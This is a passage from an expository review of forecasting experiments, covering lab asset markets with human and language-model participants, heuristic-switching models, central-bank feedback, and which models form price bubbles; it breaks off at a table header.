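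The second group has a strong reason to change its forecasts, because its members can reduce their errors by moving closer to each other, even though this does not bring the price towards 60. The first group has little reason to change. Anufriev and Hommes found the same convergence in the experiments. In all twenty asset markets, forecasts were scattered over the first few periods and then very close together, though participants could not communicate and had only the price record in common. *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* attributes the 2008 bubbles to participants' shared habit of chasing the trend. Once forecasts are close together, nearly all of the remaining error is shared, and six people affect the price much as one person would.

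### Switching between simple rules

Members of each group settled on the same forecasting rule, but the rule varied between groups. In 1997 and 1998, the economists William Brock and Cars Hommes proposed models in which investors choose among a few forecasting rules and move towards those that have recently predicted well. Anufriev and Hommes adapted this idea, known as heuristic switching, to the laboratory data.

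They took the rules from the participants. In the 2005 experiment, a short linear rule described 63 of the 84 people, usually explaining more than 80% of the variation in their forecasts. People in the markets that settled often used adaptive forecasts. In the swinging markets many followed trends, with g between 0.4 and 1.3. Others used an "anchoring and adjustment" rule, which adds the latest price change to an anchor halfway between the last price and a long-run level. Because participants may not know the fundamental price, the model uses the average of all past prices as the long-run level:

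forecast = ½ × (average past price + last price) + (last price − price before that).

Each rule has a running score,

score = −(latest error)² + η × previous score

where η, between 0 and 1, is how much weight people give to the more distant past. The share of people using a rule is then

new share = δ × old share + (1 − δ) × exp(β × score) / (sum of exp(β × score) over all rules).

Here δ is the fraction of people who keep their rule in a given period without reconsidering it. β (unrelated to the β in the bias test) measures how strongly the others respond to differences in score. At β = 0 they spread evenly over the rules whatever the scores, and as β grows without limit they all pick the highest-scoring rule.

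Suppose half of the group uses each of two rules, whose latest forecasts missed by 1 and by 2. With no memory, the rules' scores are −1 and −4. If β is 0.4, 77% of those who reconsider choose the better rule. If only a fifth of the group reconsiders, that rule's share rises from 50% to about 55%.

The model explains how prices can behave differently in identical markets. If most of a group happens to start with adaptive forecasts, the price moves smoothly, so adaptive forecasts do well and more people adopt them. Trend following does well when most people start with it, because their forecasts create trends in the price. Anufriev and colleagues applied the same model to the 2003 experiment. Under negative feedback, the adaptive rule became dominant in the first few periods and brought the price to 60, while under positive feedback the trend-following rule became dominant.

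Some people behaved this way in the individual records. One participant in a market with swinging prices predicted that the next price would equal the last one until period 24, then began to follow the trend, but returned to the old rule around the times when a turn seemed due. Others did not learn this way. A participant in another group extrapolated strongly until nearly the end, despite very large errors, and therefore low earnings, each time the price turned.

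Anufriev and Hommes report that the model, with only three free parameters, predicted prices better than rational expectations, models in which everybody uses one rule, and a purely statistical equation using the last two prices. This held for both the data used to fit the model and later periods left out of the fitting. Much of this evidence concerns predictions one period ahead, which is an easier test because the model gets the true price history at every step and its errors don't accumulate. The rules also came from some of the participants whose markets the model then predicted. The results are good evidence that people mix and change simple rules, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

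### A bubble and crash, period by period

A small example in the 2008 asset market shows how switching between rules can produce a bubble and then a crash. The group uses only two rules, naive forecasting and straight-line trend following with g = 2, and half the group starts with each. In every period a fifth of the group reconsiders, and those who do all choose the rule whose forecast was closer to the latest price. This corresponds to δ = 0.8, η = 0 and an unlimited β. Forecasts must lie between 0 and 1000. The price has been at 60 until a chance event raises it to 65 in period 1.

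| Period | Price | Share following the trend | Rule that did better on the last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50% | neither |
| 4 | 77 | 60% | trend |
| 8 | 100 | 84% | trend |
| 12 | 196 | 93% | trend |
| 14 | 381 | 96% | trend |
| 16 | 922 | 97% | trend |
| 18 | 954 | 98% | trend |
| 19 | 913 | 79% | naive |
| 21 | 700 | 50% | naive |
| 23 | 284 | 68% | trend |
| 25 | 17 | 80% | trend |

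With the group evenly split, its average extrapolation strength is 1, just inside the stable range. If nobody switched rules, the accident would cause slow waves that die out. But the small rise that follows the accident favours the trend followers. Their share grows, the average extrapolation strength passes 1.05, and the market becomes unstable. In period 16, trend followers miss by 309 and naive forecasters by 541. Both errors are too large to earn anything, but people still move to trend following because its error is smaller.

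The price stops rising because forecasts are capped at 1000. When nearly everyone forecasts 1000, the price can't go above 955. Trend followers then extend a flat line and forecast about 955, which produces a price of 913 because a dividend of 3 is far too small to justify a price that high. After that, the line they extend points downwards. Naive forecasts do better for three periods around the top, and the trend followers' share drops from 98% to 50%, which slows the fall but doesn't stop it. Once the price is dropping by more than 100 a period, trend following does better again and pushes the price far below 60.

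The log deviation in this run grows by 0.21 in period 5 and by 0.51 in period 16, an acceleration much like the one Hüsler and colleagues found. A growing share of trend followers is enough to produce it, without any forecaster anchoring on the price level. The 2008 price records are therefore compatible with more than one account of what participants were thinking.

### Larger groups, experience and longer horizons

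Six students facing an unfamiliar task may be a poor guide to a market with thousands of professionals, partly because one person in a group of six can move the price a great deal. If one of them types 800 instead of 80, the average forecast rises by 120 and the price by 114. In a group of 100, the same mistake raises the price by about 7.

Economists have since run this kind of market with up to 100 paid participants, and large bubbles still appeared. The split into common and dispersion error suggests why. Individual errors cancel out more in a larger group, so a trend is less likely to start by accident, but a larger group doesn't remove the error people share when they all see the same trend on the screen and extend it.

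Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2021), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, found that bubbles kept forming even among participants who had already been through them. Participants learn from a bubble that other people follow trends, and given how they are paid, someone who expects others to follow the trend does best by following it too, until the turning point.

Forecasting further ahead seems to make markets more stable. Evans, Hommes and colleagues varied how far into the future participants had to forecast in an asset market. Their theory implies that longer horizons weaken expectations feedback, and the results were consistent with it. Markets with only short-horizon forecasters strayed far from rational expectations for long stretches, while markets with even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters converged. This resembles the housing experiment, in which builders steadied the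 price by weakening the overall feedback. In both experiments, some participants' tasks led them to behave differently from the speculators, and nobody had to become a better forecaster.

### Central banks as a source of negative feedback

Inflation also depends on expectations. Firms that expect prices in general to rise will raise their own. If interest rates don't change, higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people spend more and push prices up further. Both effects are positive feedback, and a central bank can counter them by raising the interest rate when inflation rises.

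A stripped-down version of the standard model shows how much this matters. Measure everything as a deviation from its normal level. Let inflation equal expected inflation, minus k times the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), and let the central bank set the interest rate at φ times inflation. Solving for inflation gives

inflation = (1 + k)/(1 + kφ) × expected inflation.

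The fraction is the feedback strength. With k = 0.3, it is 1.13 if the bank raises the interest rate by half a point for each point of inflation, exactly 1 if it raises it by one point, 0.90 at one and a half points, and 0.59 at four. Economists call the advice to raise the rate by more than one point the Taylor principle. In this simple model, following it is the same as keeping the feedback strength below 1.

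Several teams have tested the idea by having participants forecast inflation in small artificial economies built on the New Keynesian model, the standard model in central bank research. Linta's review of this work lists Pfajfar and Žakelj (2018), Kryvtsov and Petersen (2019), and Assenza and colleagues (2021) among the studies that tie negative feedback to how strongly the central bank reacts. Researchers have generally found that groups can reach the rational outcome even when individual forecasts are biased, as long as the economy has enough negative feedback.

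Central banks may need to respond to inflation more strongly than the Taylor principle requires. In the housing experiment, none of the markets with a feedback strength of 0.86 settled, and all of those at 0.71 did. If the same held for inflation, feedback would still be too strong when a bank moves its interest rate by one and a half points for each point of inflation, and the simple model would call for a move of nearly three. This comparison is rough because the simple model leaves out expectations about output, which matter a good deal in the full model.

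### Feedback and persistence

A central bank might steady inflation by changing how forecasts turn into inflation, through its reaction, and possibly also by changing how people forecast. Linta's own experiment, with 143 mostly undergraduate participants in Toulouse, tries to isolate the effect on how people forecast.

Participants forecast a number for 45 periods, each time two steps past the latest value they could see. The number followed

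value = ρ × last value + δ × average forecast + shock

In half of the treatments, the feedback strength δ was zero and people forecast alone. In the other half, δ was −0.5, so a one-unit rise in a group's average forecast lowered the value by half a unit. These participants forecast in groups of six and were told in their instructions that the feedback was negative. Linta also varied the persistence of shocks, ρ. When ρ was zero, a shock was gone by the next period, and when ρ was 0.9, most of it carried over. Everyone faced the same sequence of shocks.

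The slopes from the bias test were negative in all four treatments, which means that people overreacted to the latest value.

| | No feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks vanish at once (ρ = 0) | −0.65 | −0.49 |
| Shocks persist (ρ = 0.9) | −0.24 | −0.20 |

Without feedback or persistence, the latest value contains no information about the future, and the best forecast is always zero. People still moved their forecasts by about 0.65 for each unit of the latest value. With high persistence and no feedback, the best forecast moves by 0.81 for each unit, and theirs moved by about 1.05. Participants seem to have relied on the latest value in both cases, which caused less error under high persistence because the value was informative there.

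Negative feedback reduced the overreaction by 0.15 (standard error 0.07) when shocks vanished immediately. When shocks persisted, the reduction was 0.04 (standard error 0.06), which is not distinguishable from zero.

Linta argues that the reduction in overreaction reflects a real change in how people forecast. Her calculations imply that if people had kept the rule they would have used without feedback, measured overreaction would have risen under negative feedback, because forecasts that overshoot push the value the other way. If she is right, people's knowledge of the feedback matters, and a central bank gains something by explaining in advance how it will react, beyond what the reaction itself achieves. Some overreaction remains, so in her version of the New Keynesian model the bank must respond more strongly than it would if expectations were rational, but less strongly than if people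 only looked backwards.

The weak result for persistent shocks fits this argument poorly, because people's mistakes lasted longest under those shocks. An observation still predicted people's errors several periods later when shocks persisted, with or without feedback, but stopped predicting them after one period when shocks vanished at once.

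## Markets filled with copies of one language model

Six copies of one language model are alike from the start, unlike the students in Amsterdam, who began with different forecasting habits and came to forecast alike. The copies' effect on the price depends on the model. Some models produce larger bubbles than the students did, and others forecast 60 in every period.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the one-period markets

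Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the first of these replications in March and April 2024. They tested every combination of their three memory settings and three temperatures under both positive and negative feedback. Their most detailed results are for a memory of 3 and a temperature of 1, which they chose because those settings produced markets that looked most like the human ones. Some of the resemblance to people therefore comes from that choice.

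Under negative feedback, people usually brought the price to 60 within ten periods. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 about 25. With GPT-3.5, the price swings sometimes grew before they shrank.

Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5's forecasts moved the price in long, slow waves, and it had not settled at 60 by the end. With GPT-4, the price settled quickly, but slightly above 60, as it had with some human groups. Such a price can last because the forecasts behind it are nearly self-fulfilling.

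To compare strategies, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted the same short rule to each agent that Heemeijer and colleagues had fitted to people. The rule includes the extrapolation strength g, which averaged 0.67 among people under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. GPT-4's values were similar. GPT-3.5 extrapolated more strongly than people under positive feedback. Under negative feedback, its g was near zero, apart from slightly positive values at low temperature. Both models followed trends only in the market where doing so is profitable. It is unclear from the experiment whether they learned this from their earnings or inferred it from the cover story, which describes how forecasts affect demand and supply.

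The agents differed from one another much less than people did. Under positive feedback, the human estimates formed two clusters, one of trend followers who started from the last price and one of people who combined the last price with their own previous forecast. The agents did not form the first cluster. Under negative feedback, all the agents appeared to be naive forecasters, who expect the next price to equal the last one.

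The paper's closing discussion describes the agents as less naive than people in negative-feedback markets and more attached to their own earlier forecasts. The paper's estimates are a better guide than this description, but they leave out the periods before at least four of the six forecasts were within 5% of the price. If all the forecasters were purely naive, about half of the initial deviation would remain after 15 periods. GPT-4's agents had settled by then, so they probably did something better than naive forecasting early on.

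Memory affected stability more than temperature did. With a memory of 3 or 5, GPT-4's negative-feedback markets settled within 15 periods even at a temperature of 0.3. With a memory of 1, its markets didn't settle under either positive or negative feedback. Under negative feedback, the forecasts stayed so far from the price that the opening phase never ended, so g could not be estimated. These agents lacked only the explanations they had written more than one period earlier. The paper doesn't explain why those explanations mattered so much. A developer might cut them to save money without realizing that market stability depended on them.

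### How a GPT-3.5 boom ended

In one of GPT-3.5's positive-feedback markets, the price rose for most of the experiment and then began to fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues read the agents' explanations from around the turning point to find out why.

In period 36, the agents justified higher forecasts by citing the upward trend. In period 38, one agent lowered its forecast slightly, though it stayed above the current price. In period 39, another agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 euros, and the price stopped rising. That agent's explanation did not match its lower forecast: "Observing the continuing upward trend, I predict the market price to rise further".

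The researchers attribute the mismatch to the randomness of the model's output at a temperature of 1. A very small random change was enough to cause it. If one of the six agents cuts its forecast by 2.5 euros and nothing else changes, the price falls by 0.40 euros, which is less than a typical random shock in this market.

The pricing formula helps to explain why the boom was fragile. Suppose that every agent forecasts the last price plus a fixed step d. The price then rises by smaller and smaller amounts until it levels off at 60 + 20d. With a step of 2 euros, for example, it levels off at 100. The agents must therefore keep increasing their step to keep a boom going. The low forecast in period 39 probably affected when this boom ended more than whether it ended.

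After the price flattened, the agents' written explanations changed more slowly than their forecasts. In period 41, most agents still wrote optimistically while lowering their forecasts. In period 42, one expected a rebound and another expected a further decline. Eventually all six lowered their forecasts as the price fell, and it kept falling until the experiment ended.

An agent's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence about any single forecast, especially near a turning point. It is more useful when considered across many forecasts. Over the whole boom, the agents mostly wrote like trend followers, and the estimates of g show that they mostly forecast that way too.

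### Fifteen models in the asset market

The asset market is a harder test than the one-period markets because participants forecast two periods past the last known price and their forecasts can go as high as 1000. Saxena and colleagues ran 188 such markets, each with six copies of a single model. The table shows ten of their fifteen models and the six human groups from the 2008 experiment. A market has a bubble if its price stays above 300 for at least three periods.

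| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
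| OLMO-Instruct | 20 | 0% | 68 | 77 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles: OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, the two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and OLMO-Think from the research institute Ai2. OLMO-Think's average peak price was 954, almost exactly the highest the formula allows when all forecasts are capped at 1000, so nearly all of its markets must have reached that limit.

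Qwen3-32B was the only model whose markets turned out differently from one run to the next. Six of its fifteen markets formed bubbles, some settled at 60, and the rest did neither.

Qwen3-14B comes closest to the human results overall, but its bubbles grow faster and shrink more slowly. With copies of the model trading, bubbles took 6.6 periods on average to reach their peak, compared with 15.6 when students traded. They then took another 8.6 periods to lose half their height, compared with 3.2 for the students' bubbles.

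Most of the models' bubbles were speculative, meaning that they grew significantly faster than the 5% per period that rational expectations allow. These included all the bubbles formed by o3-mini and Qwen3-32B, 95% of Qwen3-14B's and 71% of OLMO-Think's. The statistical test identified only one of o3's six bubbles as speculative, but it can miss speculative bubbles that grow very unevenly, and the other five were more likely of this kind than rational. They reached an average peak of 810 in about eight periods. A rational bubble would have to start about 500 above the fundamental price to do that, and the models were told that early prices would very likely be between 0 and 100.

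Seven models formed no bubbles but still forecast with a systematic bias. They are GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, OLMO-Instruct, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and two small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their average prices lay between 58 and 76. To test for bias, Saxena and colleagues estimated, for each agent,

price = constant + slope × forecast.

Unbiased forecasts give a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. At least 79% of the agents in each of these seven models failed the test.

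The share of agents that fail the bias test does not measure how large their forecast errors were. Prices in GPT-4.1's markets stayed near 60, yet 81% of its agents failed. Prices in o3's markets reached the hundreds, but only 22% of its agents failed, so by this measure o3 would look slightly more rational than GPT-5 Mini. Large errors during a short bubble make the test's estimates imprecise, so they rarely differ significantly from the unbiased values. When prices are stable, the same test can detect a bias of a few cents.

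The remaining three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. All six copies of Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. Every other model had some dispersion error, meaning that its copies gave different forecasts despite having identical instructions. In the bubble markets, the error the copies shared was usually larger than their dispersion error, as it had been among people, except with o3-mini.

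Two other studies from 2025 are consistent with the results in which markets stayed calm. According to Saxena and colleagues, Matteo Muntoni's *AI Expectations and Market Stability* found that older models are less prone to bubbles than people, though their forecasts are not rational. *Large Language Models as Simulated Human Investors*, by Wang, Xu and Zhang, reported that newer reasoning models behave as fundamentalists. The five models that form bubbles show that these findings depended on which models the researchers picked, so the two studies alone are not enough to conclude that language models calm a market.

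The differences between models also seem to be stable across settings. Saxena and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1 and the memory from 0 to 4 for one model of each type. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in 56 of 58 markets, and OLMO-Instruct never did. Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60, although most of its settings had only one run. Memory affected these models far less than it affected GPT-4 in the one-period markets.

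### Capability, extrapolation and reasoning

Saxena and colleagues explain the three patterns by two properties of a model, its general capability and how aggressively it extrapolates. They measured general capability by averaging the model's scores on three difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming.

The test of aggressiveness gave every model the same short price history: 53.65, 55.18, 57.52, 60.47, 63.49 and 67.47. Each model forecast the price two periods after the last one, and its five answers were averaged. A fundamentalist would answer 60 and a naive forecaster 67.47. Repeating the latest change for two periods gives 75.4, and repeating the latest percentage change gives 76.2. The changes had been getting larger, and a forecaster who extended that pattern would answer about 78.3.

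Low-capability models that extrapolated cautiously formed no bubbles, but their forecasts were biased. Mid-capability models that extrapolated aggressively formed bubbles. The most capable models generally forecast 60 in the market, however strongly they extrapolated in the snapshot. The researchers suggest that inflating a bubble takes some skill, because an agent has to detect that a price rise is accelerating and extend the acceleration. In their view, a more skilled agent works out that the asset is worth 60.

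Fifteen models are a small sample for a two-dimensional pattern, particularly when the researchers could see the outcomes before deciding what counted as middling. The idea that bubbles need accelerating forecasts is also too strict. If everyone extends a straight line over two periods, g is 2, and that alone makes the price explode. A forecaster who forgets that the target is two periods away, and adds the latest change only once, has a g of 1, just inside the stable range. In the price history above, this mistake would produce a forecast of 71.5. Weaker models might avoid bubbles partly by making this kind of mistake.

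Better evidence comes from an experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The model writes a long block of intermediate text before it answers when reasoning is on, and only a short explanation with its forecast when reasoning is off. Qwen3-14B formed speculative bubbles in the markets with reasoning on, but in none of 40 markets with reasoning off. The model was the same in both cases, so the additional reasoning caused the bubbles. Turning it off did not make the forecasts rational, since 90% of the agents were still biased.

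The two OLMO models show the same pattern. Both have 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Ai2 trained OLMO-Think to reason at length and OLMO-Instruct to answer directly. Bubbles formed in all 17 OLMO-Think markets and in none of the 20 OLMO-Instruct markets, though the models' training also differed in other ways.

All five bubble-forming models reason at length before answering, but so do the three that stay near 60 and the two small DeepSeek models, which form no bubbles. Lengthy reasoning seems to help a model carry out whatever approach it uses, which was extrapolation for Qwen3-14B and valuing the asset for Gemini-3-Flash.

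In a further test, Saxena and colleagues left Qwen3-14B's reasoning off but asked it to look for quadratic, exponential and other nonlinear trends. Bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 markets. Because they also told the agents to think step by step and to extrapolate the trends they saw, the test doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinear methods, but it does show that a few sentences in a prompt can make a calm market unstable.

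The agents' explanations fit a similar pattern. The researchers had Gemma label whether each explanation used nonlinear extrapolation and whether it used a fundamental price, then checked a sample of 200 labels by hand. In markets with bubbles, many explanations used nonlinear extrapolation and few used a fundamental price. GPT-4.1 was an exception. Like the GPT-3.5 agent in period 39, it gave more cautious forecasts than its explanations implied. It often described nonlinear methods but moderated its forecasts on the way up, so the price rose in roughly a straight line instead of accelerating.

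### Forecasting series that do not react

Positive feedback rewards trend following, so an agent that follows trends in a market with positive feedback may have adapted to that market. Having the model forecast a series that its forecasts do not affect shows whether it extrapolates trends without that reward.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns on ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their likely return the following week. They did this for 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people had competed at the same task. Both people and GPT-4o favoured stocks that had recently done well. GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before it, while people gave it about three times the weight. Actual returns tended to reverse, so GPT-4o's rankings were, on average,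 worse than random.

GPT-4o might have seen these stocks' later history during training, even though the prompts gave no names, so Chen and colleagues built similar contests from 2024 returns, which the training data could not have contained. The weight on the latest week hardly changed. It also changed little when they relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows, which suggests that GPT-4o extrapolates sequences of numbers whatever they stand for.

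GPT-4o put more weight on recent gains than on recent losses, whereas people reacted more strongly to losses. If GPT-4o did the same in a positive-feedback market, it would push prices up more strongly during a boom than it would push them down during a decline. Rankings alone don't measure how large that effect would be.

Better prompts only partly reduced extrapolation. The most effective one, which had GPT-4o reflect on a well-known study of investors' expectations and then write itself a new prompt, reduced it by about 30%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed much the same pattern as GPT-4o when forecasting the American stock market from its monthly returns.

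Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reached a more favourable result with artificial data. Their series followed

value = ρ × last value + shock

where ρ, the persistence, ranged from 0 to 1. Each model saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next ones. From the forecasts, the researchers calculated the persistence that the model seemed to assume. For forecasts one step ahead, the largest models they tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, assumed almost exactly the true persistence. The smaller models, among which they counted GPT-4o, assumed too much, especially when the true value was low. That is also the usual human mistake.

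In their five-step forecasts, the large models assumed too much persistence as well. But this measure magnifies small errors. If the true persistence is 0.4, the best five-step forecast moves by only 0.01 for each unit of the latest value. A forecast that moves by 0.1 is off by only 0.09, but it implies a persistence of 0.63. When Bini and colleagues told the large models which kind of process generated the series, even their one-step forecasts became biased, whereas the same information had not affected people in the original experiment.

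The two studies conflict less than they appear to. GPT-4o extrapolates too much in both. The artificial series never reverse, so a forecaster biased towards persistence is at worst somewhat overconfident, while the same bias gives the wrong sign for weekly stock returns. But size alone does not seem to prevent excessive extrapolation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer than the large models that did well on the artificial series.

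Gusella and Vicario gave GPT-4o-mini the current price, the previous price and the fundamental value, and asked how likely it would be to use each of two ready-made rules, one fundamentalist and one trend-following. Using monthly data on the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2020, the model gave the fundamentalist rule a probability of about 70% in the early 1990s. It then leaned towards trend following before the dot-com crash and again before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, as human investors appear to have done.

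They also varied the numbers artificially. When the price was below the fundamental value, GPT-4o-mini preferred the fundamentalist rule, whichever way the price was moving. When the price was above the fundamental value, trend following became more likely, especially if the price was already falling. If the price was above the fundamental value and still rising, a larger gap made the model favour the fundamentalist rule more. When the rules were combined, the expected price always moved towards the fundamental value.

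The same model, GPT-4o Mini, did worse in the asset market, where its average price was 76 and all of its agents were biased. The prompts differ in many ways, but the most notable difference is that Gusella and Vicario told the model the fundamental value, whereas in the asset market it had to calculate the value from the dividend and the interest rate. A model may follow a fundamental price it is given but fail to calculate one itself.

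### What the models remembered

The asset-market experiment was published in 2008, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of it. An agent that recognised the experiment could repeat a result from that data instead of forming an expectation.

To check whether the models remembered the original experiment, Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' explanations for telltale words, such as the names of the original researchers. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from and what it had found. Separately, they told each model that bubbles form in the experiment and asked how high the price goes. They asked each question five times.

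Four models, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, correctly identified the paper and its authors. These four and Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe the main finding, though not on every attempt. None of the models knew the bubbles' height. They mostly guessed between 100 and 300, but the right answer is close to 1000. The other ten models showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

The agents seldom mentioned the experiment while forecasting. The clearest case was o3, which used the word "laboratory" in 311 of its 1,800 explanations. It used the word when working out how to earn more, and did not try to reproduce what people had done. Words that pointed directly to the published research appeared only once or twice. Gemini-3-Flash used a few suspicious phrases. In markets shared with other models, it also sometimes referred to the price formula, which isn't in its instructions but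 which it could have known from any finance textbook.

All three models that forecast at or near 60 are among the five that showed some recognition of the experiment. But o3 also knew the experiment and formed a bubble every time, and GPT-4.1 knew it and produced small, biased swings, so recognition alone does not lead to a forecast of 60. The three models that forecast near 60 also did not copy the published result, in which prices depart from 60. Saxena and colleagues conclude that memory does not drive the models' main behaviour.

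That conclusion is reasonable for the bubbles. Qwen3-14B, which resembled people most closely, showed no recognition, so its bubbles probably did not come from the 2008 paper. It may still have learned from a lot of general writing about booms and crashes, which these tests would not detect.

The conclusion is less secure for the forecasts of 60. A model can fail to reproduce the height of the bubbles and still have memorized the fundamental price of 60. Saxena and colleagues kept the original numbers in all their markets. Using a dividend of 4 and an interest rate of 8% would help to settle the matter, because the fundamental price would then be 50. An agent that calculated the price would forecast 50, while one relying on memorized results might still forecast 60.

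### Whether a forecast of 60 is rational

Suppose the models did calculate 60 for themselves. When all six agents in a market forecast 60, the price is 60 and no forecast is wrong, so their expectations meet the definition of rational expectations. But an agent that forecast 60 no matter what the others did would produce the same record. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that such an agent, a fundamentalist, is not rational in general.

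Observing a market of identical copies cannot distinguish the two. Every copy divides 3 by 0.05, gets 60, and then sees a price that confirms it. None of them has to consider what to do if the others are wrong, but the human participant who gave up on 60 in the 2005 experiment did. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash also give up on 60 when surrounded by trend followers, so their stability depends on how the other participants forecast.

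Participants in the asset market can also find 60 unusually easily, because the instructions state the average dividend and the interest rate. In the one-period markets, where participants have no dividend to work from, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60. Investors in a real share know neither its average future dividend nor the right discount rate. Two copies of a capable model would probably still value the share alike, but both could be wrong.

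The newest OpenAI and Google models in these experiments, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, are smaller, cheaper models that their developers sell alongside larger ones. Nobody appears to have published a forecasting-market test of the leading models of late 2026. The pattern across the fifteen models suggests that these leading models would forecast 60. The main reason to doubt this is that o3, OpenAI's most capable reasoning model when it came out in 2025, formed a bubble in all six of its markets.

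## Markets that mix models, and agents that adapt to one another

Investors who use AI are unlikely to all use the same model, so Saxena and colleagues also ran the asset market with a different model in each of the six seats. They chose models that had behaved predictably when trading only with copies of themselves: two that always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that made biased forecasts without forming bubbles (Gemma and R1-Llama, a small DeepSeek model), and two that kept the price at or near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini).

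The researchers ran this mixture 50 times with identical instructions and settings, so the runs could differ only because of randomness in the models' output. Bubbles formed in 26 of the runs, or 52%. With only 50 runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 38% and 66%.

The runs also varied in when the price moved and by how much. The table groups them by the standard deviation of the price in the first and last 25 periods. "Little movement" means a standard deviation below 20 in both halves, and "large swings" means one above 100.

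| What the price did | Temperature 1.0 (50 runs) | Temperature 0.7 (17 runs) | Temperature 0.3 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bubble, little movement | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| No bubble, more movement | 18% | 24% | 25% |
| Bubble, large swings in the first half only | 30% | 12% | 45% |
| Bubble, large swings in the second half only | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Bubble, large swings in both halves | 10% | 29% | 10% |

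In six of the 50 main runs, the large swings came only after 25 relatively calm periods, so early calm did not guarantee that a run would stay stable. Even the calm periods could include sizeable swings, because a standard deviation just under 100 allows them.

Lowering the temperature did not make the outcome predictable, which suggests that outcomes vary mainly because the models are mixed. But all six late bubbles occurred at a temperature of 1.0, and none occurred in the 37 runs at lower temperatures. If late bubbles were equally likely at every temperature, the chance of this would be only about 3%. It may take a very unusual forecast to disturb a settled market, and models produce fewer of those at low temperatures.

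### Why other agents must have joined in

Only two of the six models form bubbles on their own, so it is worth asking whether those two could have caused the bubbles without help. Suppose that n agents extend a straight line, with an extrapolation strength g of 2, and the rest forecast 60 whatever happens. Deviations from 60 then follow

x(t) = b × (n/6) × [3x(t−1) − 2x(t−2)].

They die out if the group's average g is below 1.05, the same limit as when everyone follows the trend equally strongly.

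| Agents extending the trend | Average g | Size of deviations, per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | shrinks by 20% |
| 3 | 1.00 | shrinks by 2% |
| 4 | 1.33 | grows by 13% |
| 5 | 1.67 | grows by 26% |
| 6 | 2.00 | grows by 80% in the long run |

With two trend followers among the six agents, any disturbance soon fades. Deviations grow only if at least four agents extrapolate, so at least two others must have started extrapolating too.

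This calculation simplifies the market because Gemma and R1-Llama were not true fundamentalists, but the conclusion holds under more realistic assumptions about them. If both were naive forecasters, their g would be zero and the average would not change. Even if both added the latest price change to the last price, the average g would be 1.00, still just inside the stable range.

A more serious objection is that bubble-forming models often extrapolate more steeply than a straight line. Two agents could destabilise the market by themselves if their g exceeded 3.15. But if the other four forecast 60, those two would have to forecast an average of 816 for the next period to lift the current price to 300, and a bubble is defined as a price above 300 for three periods in a row.

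Saxena and colleagues argue, without assuming any forecasting rule, that at least one of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must have abandoned its forecast of 60. These two models had looked the most rational in markets made up of their own copies. If both had stayed at 60 while the other four forecast the maximum of 1000, the price could not have exceeded about 657 (the paper gives 654.5). Actual prices went well above that.

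The forecast errors also suggest that agents adapted. Error shared by the whole group made up 41% of the total, and disagreement between agents made up the rest. If two agents had forecast high prices while four stayed at 60, disagreement would have accounted for nearly all of the error at a steady price, and about two-thirds if the price had suddenly fallen back to 60.

The arithmetic may also explain why the same mixture of models could produce either a stable or an unstable market. A forecast of 60 earns well while the price stays close to 60, so a fundamentalist has no reason to change it, but it earns nothing once the price passes 67. If the bubble-forming models push the price that far before the disturbance fades, the fundamentalists have a reason to follow the trend, which makes the market unstable. This is an inference, but a second experiment supports its main step.

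### One newcomer among five trend followers

Saxena and colleagues placed a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how the single agent would adapt. The Qwen3-14B agents follow trends, and five trend followers are enough to make the market unstable whatever the sixth agent does. A bubble formed in every run.

Both newcomers started by forecasting 60. When the announced prices showed that this was earning them little, they began to follow the trend, much as one of the students in the 2005 experiment had done. GPT-5 Mini first blended its estimate of the fundamental price with the trend and only later relied on extrapolation alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon worked out how the other participants seemed to be forecasting, predicted their next forecasts, and based its own on the price those would produce.

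| Market | Newcomer's earnings per period | Average earnings of the Qwen3-14B agents | Periods for the bubble to reach its peak | Periods to fall to half the peak |
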